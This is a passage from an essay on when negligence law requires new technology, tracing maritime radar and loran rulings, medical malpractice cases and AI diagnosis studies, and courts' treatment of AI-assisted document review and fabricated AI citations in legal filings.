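Courts were slower to require loran. On 15 December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant*, carrying more than 27,000 tons of fuel oil, ran aground off Nantucket, about 21 miles off its intended course. The ship had two radars but no loran, and the cargo's insurer argued that the lack of loran made it unseaworthy. In *In the Matter of the Complaint of Thebes Shipping Inc* (1980), Judge Griesa rejected the argument in two sentences, reasoning that the ship's navigational equipment would have been enough if the owner had maintained it and the officers had used it properly.

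The owner lost the case over the old equipment. Four months before the grounding, a technician had written in capital letters that the ship's gyrocompass had to be replaced, and the owner did nothing. The radio direction finder, meant to show where the Nantucket lightship lay, ran on decayed cables. It probably short-circuited and kept indicating that the lightship was straight ahead, hours after the tanker had passed it. Here too the officers believed an instrument, and the owner had breached duties concerning devices much older than loran.

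### Radar becomes compulsory

No judge in these cases held a merchant ship at fault simply for having no radar. Regulators imposed that duty. On 26 November 1968 the United Nations shipping agency, then called IMCO, adopted a requirement that all ships of 1,600 tons and over carry radar, with facilities on the bridge for plotting its readings. A ship the size of the *Portland Trader* would have needed a set. But IMCO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1968) only invited governments to accept the change, so the vote did not bind shipowners.

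The United States set its own radar requirement for ships in its waters. Congress passed the Ports and Waterways Safety Act in 1972, and the Coast Guard consulted on rules in 1974, proposed them in 1976 and issued them on 31 January 1977, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 11-85* (1985). The rules applied to vessels of 1,600 tons or more. A companion provision of the same date, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 195.17-1 When required* (1977), also called for plotting facilities on the bridge. The radar requirement was still in force in August 2026, when the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.35 Equipment* listed a marine radar system first among the equipment each vessel must have.

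International law followed when a new safety convention, agreed in 1974, took effect on 25 May 1980. A protocol that took effect a year later raised the requirement to two independent radars for ships of 10,000 tons and over. South Africa reproduces the protocol in its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*.

Regulators then turned to the weakness Healy had described, officers who had a radar picture but didn't plot it. An automatic radar plotting aid tracks the dots on the radar screen and calculates their courses and speeds. Congress required ships of 10,000 tons or more carrying oil or hazardous cargo in bulk in American waters to have one by 1 July 1982. International amendments in force from September 1984 began to extend the requirement to other large ships. The Coast Guard described the equipment in those amendments as essentially what "a reasonably prudent owner or operator would utilize".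 This was the language of negligence, but shipowners no longer had to wait for a court to decide what prudence required.

Compulsory radar made maintenance more important. In June 1983, thirty-eight years after the *Thomas Barry* sailed into fog with its radar off, both radars on the tanker *Diala* failed in the Mississippi. The crew restored one picture by connecting parts of the two sets, but the river pilot refused to continue without two working radars and ordered the ship to anchor. The flooded river swept it two miles downstream and aground. The shipowner tried to make the cargo's owner share the salvage costs and lost. In *Deutsche Shell Tanker Gesellschaft mbH v. Placid Refining Company*, Politz (1993) upheld a finding that water had got into one of the radars because of poor upkeep. The manufacturer recommended an overhaul every two years, but there was no evidence of one in ten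 years.

### What AI changes

The American rule of 1977 came just over 31 years after the *Thomas Barry*'s collision in 1945, and automatic plotting took another five. Little of that time was needed to make marine radar work, since the *Barry*'s set could have detected the *Medford*. Most of the delay came from adoption, because each owner had to pay for a set, mount it on an old ship and train officers to plot. By 1961 few tramp steamers had gone to that expense, and Kilkenny judged the defendant by what other tramp steamers did.

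AI changes too quickly for that timetable, which affects courts as well as owners. Stewart decided in 1955 what an airline should have bought in 1948, and he still sent the case back for another trial. The *Diala* litigation lasted ten years. Such delays did limited harm when ships still used roughly the same device that the court had judged. Developers now replace AI systems within months, so a ruling that a program was too unreliable to require may concern one that nobody has used for years. Lawyers can still ask, as Stewart did, whether a satisfactory product was on the market at the time, but they will need new evidence for each answer.

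Radar's faults were also stable enough for captains to learn. A captain could know that low wooden boats gave a weak echo, and a court could blame him for forgetting it. If an update to an AI system removes one kind of mistake and introduces another, experience with the old version may mislead a careful user, and it becomes harder for a court to say what the user should have known.

It may also be much less clear whether a professional has AI than whether a ship had radar. Radar was a large object bolted to the ship, and for three decades the law depended on whether it was there. A captain with a set had to use it, while an owner without one was not faulted for lacking it. A professional whose office software already includes an AI assistant, or who could open one in a browser, looks more like the master of the *Thomas Barry* than the owner of the *Portland Trader*. If courts see it that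 way, the duty to use AI could arrive without a long period in which people can defend themselves by showing that others had not bought it either.

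## Can a doctor be negligent for not using AI?

Custom protects American doctors better than it protected the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally compared the doctor with members of the profession in good standing. Under that test, a patient who sues because her doctor didn't use AI will probably lose as long as most doctors work without it. Yet two American courts have ruled for patients because a precaution was omitted, even though the profession had not generally adopted it.

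### The eye-pressure test

Barbara Helling first went to the eye specialists Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin in 1959 because she was nearsighted. She saw them ten more times between September 1963 and October 1968, and they blamed her contact lenses for her complaints. At the last of these visits, Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time. She had glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the loss of sight is permanent. She was 32 and had only a narrow field of vision left.

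In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for glaucoma in patients under 40. Carey, one of the defendant doctors, put the incidence in that age group at one in 25,000 or less, against two to three percent in older people. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed, quoting Learned Hand's remark about trades that lag in adopting new devices. Because the test was cheap and harmless and called for no judgment, the court held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law and left only the damages for a new jury to decide.

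The judges did not compare the cost of testing everyone with the harm it would prevent. They said that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as people over 40. Under the Hand formula the duty is less obvious. At a hypothetical $5 per test, testing 25,000 young patients once would cost $125,000 and find a single case. The tests would also have to be repeated, because a test at 25 will not find a disease that begins at 30. The loss of a young woman's sight may still outweigh the cost of several rounds of testing.

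The judges also overestimated the test, seeing "no doubt" that it would detect glaucoma. Five years later, in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the same court recounted evidence that early in the disease, eye pressure can swing from normal to clearly abnormal within 24 hours. Elisabeth Gates had a borderline reading and soon afterwards a normal one. Her doctors went on treating her for contact-lens trouble for two years, and she ended up functionally blind. When a court declares a duty as a matter of law, as the *Helling* court did, the jury doesn't get to decide whether the device is reliable.

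Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling* but not the reasoning. The doctors had done everything their profession prescribed, and he thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call them careless. He thought the court was imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and should have said so. He would have justified it on the grounds that the doctors could have prevented the harm and the patient should not have to bear it.

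The state legislature responded in 1975. The original bill would have measured doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession. A House committee report said the bill would restore the law as it stood before *Helling*. The version that passed replaced "practiced" with "possessed". The majority in *Gates* held that the new wording left room for *Helling*, since nobody argued that eye specialists lacked the skill to do the extra tests. Two judges dissented on this point because they did not believe one word could defeat the legislature's purpose.

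In a lawsuit over a doctor's failure to use AI, it would matter a great deal whether the law asks what doctors practice or what skill they possess. If it asks what they practice, the fact that doctors generally don't use AI is close to a complete defense. If it asks what skill they possess, a doctor who could open a diagnostic program on her office computer arguably already has the skill to use it, whatever her colleagues do.

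### The carbon dioxide monitor

On 7 November 1987 LaVerne Thompson, a healthy 36-year-old, had elective surgery under general anesthesia at the Washington Hospital Center. Her family alleged that the nurse-anesthetist had put the breathing tube into her esophagus instead of her windpipe. The supervising doctor checked the tube by watching Thompson's chest and listening for breath sounds. Some minutes later the surgeon noticed that her blood was abnormally dark. Her heart stopped. The staff revived her, but the lack of oxygen had caused catastrophic brain damage.

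A capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, would have given an early warning, but the hospital had not supplied one. The nurse and the supervising doctor settled during the trial. The jury awarded Thompson $4.586 million against the hospital, which appealed, arguing that the family had not proved any standard requiring the monitor. In *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center* (1990), the D.C. Court of Appeals held that a reasonable juror could find that a prudent hospital of this kind, by national standards, would have had a capnograph in November 1987.

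The evidence was thinner than one might expect. The family's expert came from a Los Angeles hospital that had the monitors by 1985, and he knew of four other large hospitals that had installed them, but he gave no national figure. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center*, he relied on two documents. The Harvard hospitals' monitoring standards, published in August 1986, called carbon dioxide monitoring "an emerging standard" and "strongly preferred". The standards that the American anesthesiologists' national society approved that October only "encouraged" it.

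The defense's evidence then strengthened the family's case. The hospital's expert testified that the Iowa hospital where he worked had put monitors in every operating room by early 1986, and that many other hospitals were adopting them by 1987. The defendant hospital's chairman of anesthesiology had requested monitors around the start of 1987, writing in his requisition that without them the hospital would "fail to meet the national standard of care". He wanted them working by July, four months before Thompson's operation (Cass, 1991, *From the Literature*). At trial he said that no standard had existed in November 1987, but the jury could believe his requisition instead.

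So the family could win without a binding rule or proof that most hospitals had the device. The evidence was similar in the *Portland Trader* case, where the shipowner won because the use of radar was still in transition. The judge in that case decided the facts himself, whereas a jury decided them in the family's case and the appeal judges asked only whether its view was reasonable. Another jury could have cleared the hospital on the same evidence, so the family's win does not establish that every large American hospital had a duty to own a capnograph by November 1987.

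The doctors' requisition for monitors was probably the most damaging document. The hospital would have been easier to defend if they had never asked, which gives hospitals an awkward incentive not to investigate better technology. Today a hospital that pilots an AI system, finds that it catches more cancers and then declines to pay for it leaves the same kind of record. In England, the Bolitho qualification makes it riskier for hospitals to stay willfully ignorant of such technology.

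The case also suggests that patients who sue over missing AI will often sue hospitals, since a doctor can't use a monitor that nobody has bought. Clyde & Co note that a National Health Service trust, which runs public hospitals in England, owes patients a duty it can't pass on to anyone else, and must make sure its tools are appropriate and its staff are trained to use them.

Capnographs spread much faster than marine radar. From July 1987, a Massachusetts insurer offered anesthesiologists a premium discount if they used a capnograph and an oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Cass reports that 97 percent of its members had both within six months. Epstein reports in *CT Area Hospitals Set and Meet Strict Monitoring Standards* that anesthesia chiefs in the Hartford area of Connecticut agreed on a common policy, and practice there changed in as little as two years. Insurers and department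 heads could make AI part of ordinary practice just as quickly, and a defendant would then lose the defense that others were still working without it.

### Electronic fetal monitoring

Both of those devices detected something that doctors could then treat. Electronic fetal monitoring shows that a profession can come to expect its members to use a device without good evidence that it helps patients. The monitor continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labor. Hospitals began to adopt it around 1970, hoping that doctors would see that a baby was running short of oxygen in time to prevent brain damage. In the older method, a midwife or nurse listens to the baby's heart at intervals.

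A 2017 Cochrane review by Alfirevic and colleagues pooled 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Continuous monitoring halved newborn seizures, which are rare, but made no clear difference to deaths or to cerebral palsy, the injury behind many of the largest birth lawsuits. The rate of caesarean sections was about 63 percent higher with continuous monitoring, presumably in part because doctors operated on alarming traces from healthy babies. The share of American births with electronic monitoring still rose from 45 percent in 1980 to 85 percent in 2002, according to the American obstetricians' college.

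In lawsuits, the fetal monitor has mostly supplied evidence. A hospital that uses one has a record of the whole labor, which an expert witness can reread years later, knowing that the baby was injured. Obstetricians' guidelines still accept listening to the heartbeat at intervals for women at low risk, so a hospital that does this has a defense, but it has to explain to a jury why it didn't use the machine that nearly everyone else uses.

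The trials give reason for caution about AI that finds more disease. A program may flag more abnormalities than a doctor does and still leave patients no healthier, if the extra abnormalities would never have harmed them or if false alarms lead to needless surgery. A legal duty to use AI based on detection rates alone could keep such a program in use permanently, because few hospitals would risk going without it for long enough to learn whether it helps patients.

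### The American standard since 2024

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of malpractice law, according to its press release *Torts* (2024). A restatement sets out what its drafters think the law is or should be. Courts often follow restatements but don't have to. Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025).

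This changes the question from what doctors usually do to what competent doctors would accept. UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*, a teaching text, explains that customary practice informs the standard but does not determine it. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a *JAMA* article, juries can now sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. The standard's drafters also gave weight to evidence-based practice guidelines.

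That is a limited improvement for a patient whose doctor did not use AI. She no longer needs to show that most doctors use the program if she can find experts who say that competent doctors would. But the test still refers to the profession, and the drafters did not invite judges to overrule the profession as a matter of law, as the *Helling* court did. State legislatures can also set the standard by statute, as Washington's did, and a restatement can't change a statute.

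### AI compared with doctors

Expert witnesses for such a patient could cite several results that Berz collects. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved up to 85 percent of a set of case studies, on which experienced physicians scored less than a quarter as high. The same year, researchers at Germany's Max Planck Society and elsewhere analyzed more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 realistic written cases and found that groups of AI models did better than 85 percent of the doctors. Neural networks also beat both expert and non-expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025) reports a *European Journal of Cancer* study in which commercial software misclassified fewer lung scans than human readers did.

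Several of these tests used written cases or stored images, and a patient on a ward is harder to assess. Berz cites another 2025 study in which models of a kind used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. The models were trained on historical records and did poorly on patients with abnormal vital signs, who most need a warning.

In most lawsuits, a patient who says her doctor should have used AI has to compare the doctor working with the program to the doctor working without it, not the doctor to the program. The Max Planck study helps her because it found that mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, since the people and the models made different mistakes. But Berz also cites Harvard research in which the effect of AI varied from one radiologist to another. A program that makes the average radiologist more accurate may make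 a particular good one less accurate, and the defendant will argue that it would have made him less accurate.

### What mock jurors decide

In an experiment published in 2025, researchers from Brown University and several other institutions gave 1,334 ordinary people a short account of a lawsuit over a radiologist's missed diagnosis. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the story, assigned at random, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report by the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie, gives the share who sided with the patient.

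| What the account said about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed what the AI caught did much worse than one who had no AI, by almost 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist did only slightly better than one who had no AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why telling them its error rates helped the radiologist.

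The jurors probably made too much of the last error rate. If half of the alerts are false, an alert still means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Positive results from screening tests are often much less reliable. In an example Berz gives, one percent of the women who have a routine mammogram have cancer, and the test catches 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women. Only about one positive result in eleven is then correct, and doctors still follow up all of them.

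None of the five accounts described a radiologist who had declined to use an available program, so the experiment doesn't measure the risk of going without AI. It does show a reason for hospitals to go without AI. As with the ships that carried radar, having the device and failing to heed it looks worse than not having it. The experiment also differs from a trial, since each participant read a few paragraphs and answered alone, while real jurors listen to experts and argue with each other.

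Some of the same researchers published a follow-up in March 2026 that changed only the radiologist's workflow. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 people who read about the missed brain bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75 percent thought he had failed in his duty. That fell to 53 percent when he looked both before and after seeing the AI's result, though the patient's injury was the same. Hospitals may find the second reading worth paying for as legal protection even if it catches no more bleeds. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have a strong incentive never to overrule the program: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

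People seem to treat AI differently when its advice departs from normal practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed members of the public in the United States and Germany about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system. It also surveyed German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The scenarios varied whether the system recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and whether the doctor accepted the advice.

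Among the 1,202 Americans, a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it scored 4.74. When the system recommended the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference too small to matter. Both German groups showed the same pattern. Respondents therefore judged doctors less reasonable for rejecting the system's advice when it matched standard practice, but hardly so when it went beyond standard practice. Yet a claim that doctors should have adopted a better system is strongest where that system goes beyond current practice. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and views may have changed since.

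### Lawsuits over not using AI

In May 2025, lawyers and health executives interviewed by Bloomberg Tax still described negligence claims over not using AI as a future possibility. One lawyer imagined a clinic that misses a breast cancer after choosing not to use a program that would have found it, but added, "I don't think we're there yet." Others expected lawsuits once professional bodies included AI in their guidelines.

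Published rulings will lag behind the disputes, because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest take years. Older imaging technologies suggest that the delay before the first suit is shrinking. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Leonard Berlin's 1995 study of malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first suit arising from the use of ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction. The gap was eight years for CT scans and four for MRI. Those suits concerned the use of a device, and suits over not using one might take longer, since the patient first has to learn that it existed.

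Patients may find it easier to claim that a doctor should have told them about AI than that the doctor should have used it. The court in *Gates* also held that doctors who find an abnormality must tell the patient about it and about further tests that could settle what it means. This was a separate ground from negligence in choosing the tests. If a radiologist finds a doubtful shadow and knows of an approved program that could help to classify it, a patient in Washington State could argue that the radiologist should have told her about both. She would not have to prove that a competent radiologist would have run the program, but she would have to show that she would have asked for it and that it would have helped. The argument is weaker if the radiologist saw nothing unusual, because the duty in *Gates* began with an abnormality that the doctor knew about.

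### Will the law push doctors out of diagnosis?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), expected malpractice law to go much further. (This is Ian Kerr, not the Orin Kerr of the Fourth Amendment theory.) They argue that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, the law will require hospitals to use it. Hospitals will then need and train fewer diagnostic specialists, so the records from which the machines learn will consist mostly of the machines' own diagnoses. If a machine consistently misreads some set of symptoms and doctors act on the misreading, no data will point to a better answer, and neither the machine nor an observer may detect the error. The paper calls this a "diagnostic monoculture".

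Fourth, they propose a remedy. They would make a doctor's meaningful participation part of the standard of care, so that a hospital couldn't satisfy the law with a machine alone. They admit that this would be expensive, because the hospital would pay for both the doctor and the machine.

The precedents give the first step only partial support. *Helling* shows that a court can require a whole profession to use a device, but the court later called that case unusual, and the legislature tried to reverse it within a year or so. The jury in the capnograph case considered a monitor that leading hospitals had already installed. In both cases the device was simple, and the judges regarded its results as close to conclusive. A program that is right more often than a doctor but makes errors no one can predict is a harder case.

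The danger they describe exists even if hospitals have no duty to buy AI. If a hospital installs it to save time, its doctors face the penalty found in the Brown experiment whenever they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. Froomkin and colleagues also warned that a doctor who overrode a better machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Doctors could therefore start deferring to AI long before any court requires hospitals to have it.

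The weak point is the remedy, a rule that keeps a doctor in the decision. The authors imagine a future in which doctors make results worse on average because they sometimes overrule correct diagnoses. The rule would then harm some current patients to preserve skills and data for later ones, and the authors accept that the law would have to balance the two interests. They consider other remedies, including a control group and a tax to pay for a corps of expert radiologists, which would preserve human skill without giving a less accurate person the final say on each patient. If the aim is to detect a machine's hidden errors, a panel of doctors who independently diagnose a random sample of patients might do better than a doctor who sees every case along with the machine's answer.

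Their proposal is also a limit-based rule, because it assumes that machines need human diagnoses to learn from and that people can't yet automate the search for systematic errors. If researchers solved both problems, the main safety reason for requiring a doctor would disappear, and the requirement would need another justification, such as a patient's wish to deal with a person.

### Is better accuracy enough?

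Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use AI in diagnosis only if three conditions hold. Regulators must have approved the device, since the law can't require doctors to use something unlawfully. An authoritative body must have recommended it, such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and devices for the health service. And doctors must know enough about the device's purpose, training data and limits to judge whether it suits the patient. If all three conditions hold, a doctor who doesn't use the tool has to explain why. The doctor might say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused or that the case lay outside what the tool was designed for, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

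Discussing the duty to follow a tool's result, Berz adds that the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool gave it. She mentions displays that highlight the part of an image that most influenced the tool, but concedes that these can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

Approval is the least controversial of the three conditions and will probably last. Someone who sues because a doctor ignored an unapproved program is asking a court to punish the doctor for following the rules on medical devices.

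The precedents do not strictly require the profession to have endorsed a technology before a doctor can be negligent for not using it. In the capnograph case, the national society had only encouraged use of the device. In *Helling*, the profession's standard did not require the test. English courts have also been willing to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology where a small risk of serious harm made the omission illogical. Berz's condition is better understood as a proposal about what courts should do, and its main attraction is that an individual doctor is badly placed to judge a complex program. However, endorsement does not prove benefit. The profession supported fetal monitoring for decades while the trials showed little gain for babies.

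Field evidence matters most for her third condition, transparency. Part of her argument is that doctors learn little from current approval standards about how a device performs on their own patients, there are few comparisons with individual doctors, and nobody can reliably predict when the models will fail. She concludes that the law "cannot mandate what cannot be meaningfully evaluated". Hospitals can get much of this missing information without knowing how the models work internally. If they use a program on hundreds of thousands of patients and track what happens to them, they will learn how often it helps, in which groups and with which kinds of doctor. Medicine already accepts this kind of evidence for drugs. Berz herself says that doctors can rely on a drug because it met clear standards of safety and efficacy, even if they don't know the details of the trial.

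So that part of her argument weakens as evidence accumulates. Her worry about minorities also changes, because good subgroup data would either show that the program works for a given group or justify excluding that group from the duty, as with the children in the pharmacy example. The program's performance would remain uncertain only for patients with very rare conditions, because no hospital sees enough of them.

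Berz also believes that a doctor must be able to give reasons the patient can understand, and that this is part of professional responsibility however accurate the machine becomes. A perfect record would not answer that objection. But it is a stronger reason against forcing a doctor to obey a program than against requiring her to consult one. She can run the program, look again at the place it flagged, and give her own reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. If she misses a tumor because she never ran the program, she gives the patient no reasons about the tumor at all.

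Berz accepts that the position will change as adoption settles. Custom may replace endorsement, she writes, and the ordinary Bolam and Bolitho tests will apply to doctors who depart from that custom. She thinks most areas of medicine are far from that point. Stroke care may be among the first to reach it in England, where hospitals already use AI to read brain scans and NICE has published guidance on the software.

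Endorsement can also go out of date, because a committee evaluates a particular version of a program and developers may replace it within months. Doctors could then have a presumptive duty to use the approved version and no duty to use a better one. Berz also leaves generative AI, such as chatbots, out of her article, although many doctors can use it from any computer. Clyde & Co advise that English clinicians who use a chatbot should record why they chose it, what they asked, and how they applied the answer to the patient.

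## Must lawyers use AI, check it, or both?

Some judges have told lawyers that software sorts documents before a trial better than people do. Others have fined lawyers for citing nonexistent cases that software had given them.

### How a program learns to review documents

Before a civil trial, each side must usually hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, a stage that American lawyers call discovery and English lawyers call disclosure. A large company may hold millions of emails, which lawyers used to read one by one or search for keywords. In technology-assisted review (TAR), a program learns from a lawyer's decisions about a small share of the documents, then picks out the relevant ones.

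*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes how a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada did this. Reviewers began with an ordinary search engine, read what it found and marked each document as relevant or not. They fed those decisions to a learning program first developed to filter spam, which estimated how likely every other document was to be relevant. The reviewers then read the documents most likely to be relevant first, marking each with one keystroke in about three seconds, and the program learned from these new decisions too. Finally, the team estimated how common relevant documents were at each level of the program's score to decide where to stop.

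Other systems learned from a "seed set" that lawyers had coded, and opposing lawyers could argue about what went into it. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a method that largely avoids that argument. It needs only a short query or a single relevant document to start, and it keeps learning until the reviewers have found substantially all the relevant documents.

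### People against programs

Researchers judge a document review by two measures. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. A party that hands over every document it has achieves perfect recall but very low precision.

The 2011 study used results from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology contest, which had a mock lawsuit and 836,165 real emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Law students and professional reviewers marked a sample of the documents by hand, and a senior lawyer settled any marking that a contestant appealed. Grossman and Cormack compared these manual reviews with five technology-assisted ones. The technology-assisted reviews averaged 76.7 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision, while the manual reviews averaged 59.3 and 31.7 percent. In the technology-assisted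 reviews, people read an average of only 1.9 percent of the collection.

The difference in precision was much too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. On one request, the two methods found nearly the same share of the relevant documents, but the Waterloo team handed over 2,154 documents, while the law students would have handed over about 38,000, judging by their error rates. On another request, professional reviewers found only a quarter of the relevant documents.

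Most of the misses were plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected and thought only 7 were debatable. In one document, rejected in response to a request about document destruction, the writer mentioned that he would be "shredding" until eleven.

Cormack was on the Waterloo team, and the authors picked two of the eleven contestants because those two seemed most likely to beat manual review. So the study shows that a well-run TAR process can beat ordinary reviewers, but it doesn't show how well a typical law firm would do with a typical product.

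### Permitted but not required

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, did much to get TAR accepted. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), he approved its use in appropriate cases. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he wrote that it was now settled law that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents if it wanted to. An Irish court approved TAR that year after hearing expert evidence about the 2011 study, and an English court did so in 2016.

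In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Pauline Hyles, who worked for the city's finance department, said the city had demoted her because of her race. She then asked the judge to make the city search its files with TAR instead of the keywords it preferred. He agreed that TAR was in general "cheaper, more efficient and superior to keyword searching" and would have liked the city to use it (Peck, 2016). But he refused to order it, reasoning that the party that holds the documents is best placed to decide how to search them.

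He added that TAR might one day be so widely used that declining it would be unreasonable, and wrote, "We are not there yet."

Learned Hand would have found this too generous to the city, since he did not let tug owners wait for one another to buy radios. But Peck was applying the law of discovery, not deciding whether anyone had been careless. That law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, and he said it does not require the best tool. If Hyles later showed that the city's results were deficient, the city might have to search again. Under a rule like this, courts judge the result and leave the method open, so the rule doesn't go out of date when a better tool appears. Its weakness is that Hyles had to show that documents were missing from files she had never seen.

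TAR was also less attractive to the city because the usual saving comes from paying outside lawyers for fewer hours, and the city planned to use its own salaried staff.

Judges have since pressed parties to use TAR without ordering it. Ten days after *Hyles*, a federal court in Pennsylvania held in *First Niagara Risk Management v. Folino* that a party's freedom to choose its search method is subject to proportionality. In 2020, a court-appointed special master in New Jersey refused to impose TAR on Mercedes-Benz in litigation over its diesel emissions. But he warned that if the company kept to keywords, he would have little sympathy for complaints about the cost of searching.

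Two Ontario judges had already used costs in a similar way in 2018. The losing side in Ontario usually pays part of the winner's legal bill, and the judge decides how much is reasonable. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario*, Justice Whitten reduced a bill that included legal research, remarking that counsel would have spent much less time preparing if they had used AI. In *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, Justice Perell let the winner recover the cost of computer-assisted research, which he considered necessary to modern practice. Both judges were deciding what an opponent should pay, and neither found a lawyer negligent. But a client could use the same reasoning to challenge her own lawyer's bill, and a firm that can't charge for hours a program would have saved has a good reason to buy the program.

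In England, the pressure may come from the solicitor's duty to advise clients, if judges accept the Legal Statement's example of a solicitor who never mentioned AI to the client.

### Invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight. His lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, Mata's lawyers filed supposed texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a New York federal judge fined Mata's lawyers $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the court raised questions.

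Lawyers have kept submitting AI-generated falsehoods to courts, although Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls thinking that news of the problem would spread far enough to prevent this. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It had 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 in it on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases for the United Kingdom that month.

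The number of cases can grow even as AI tools make errors less often, if enough new people start using them for court papers. The number also depends on how many users check the answers and how often an opponent or a judge notices a mistake. Many of the new users don't have lawyers and may not know that the tools make mistakes.

Specialist research tools should do better than chatbots because they retrieve documents from a database and then write an answer from them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that such tools still gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. These errors included both invented cases and real decisions cited for something the court never held. The products tested are now at least one generation old, so the current rate is probably lower, but it may not be close to zero.

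Penalties have gone up, though a penalized lawyer can still win the case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and then granted part of his motion. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge removed a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs.

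### The older duty

None of these judges needed a rule about AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, American lawyers who sign a federal court filing already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. English barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court or make points that are not properly arguable.

The English High Court relied on those duties in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, lists the powers the court identified, which range from public criticism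 and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

Under the older duty, a court also doesn't need to find out where a false citation came from. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal in which the lawyer had cited two fictitious cases. She admitted she had not checked enough, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never settled where the cases came from. The court struck out the citations and referred her for possible discipline, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

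### Rules that mention AI

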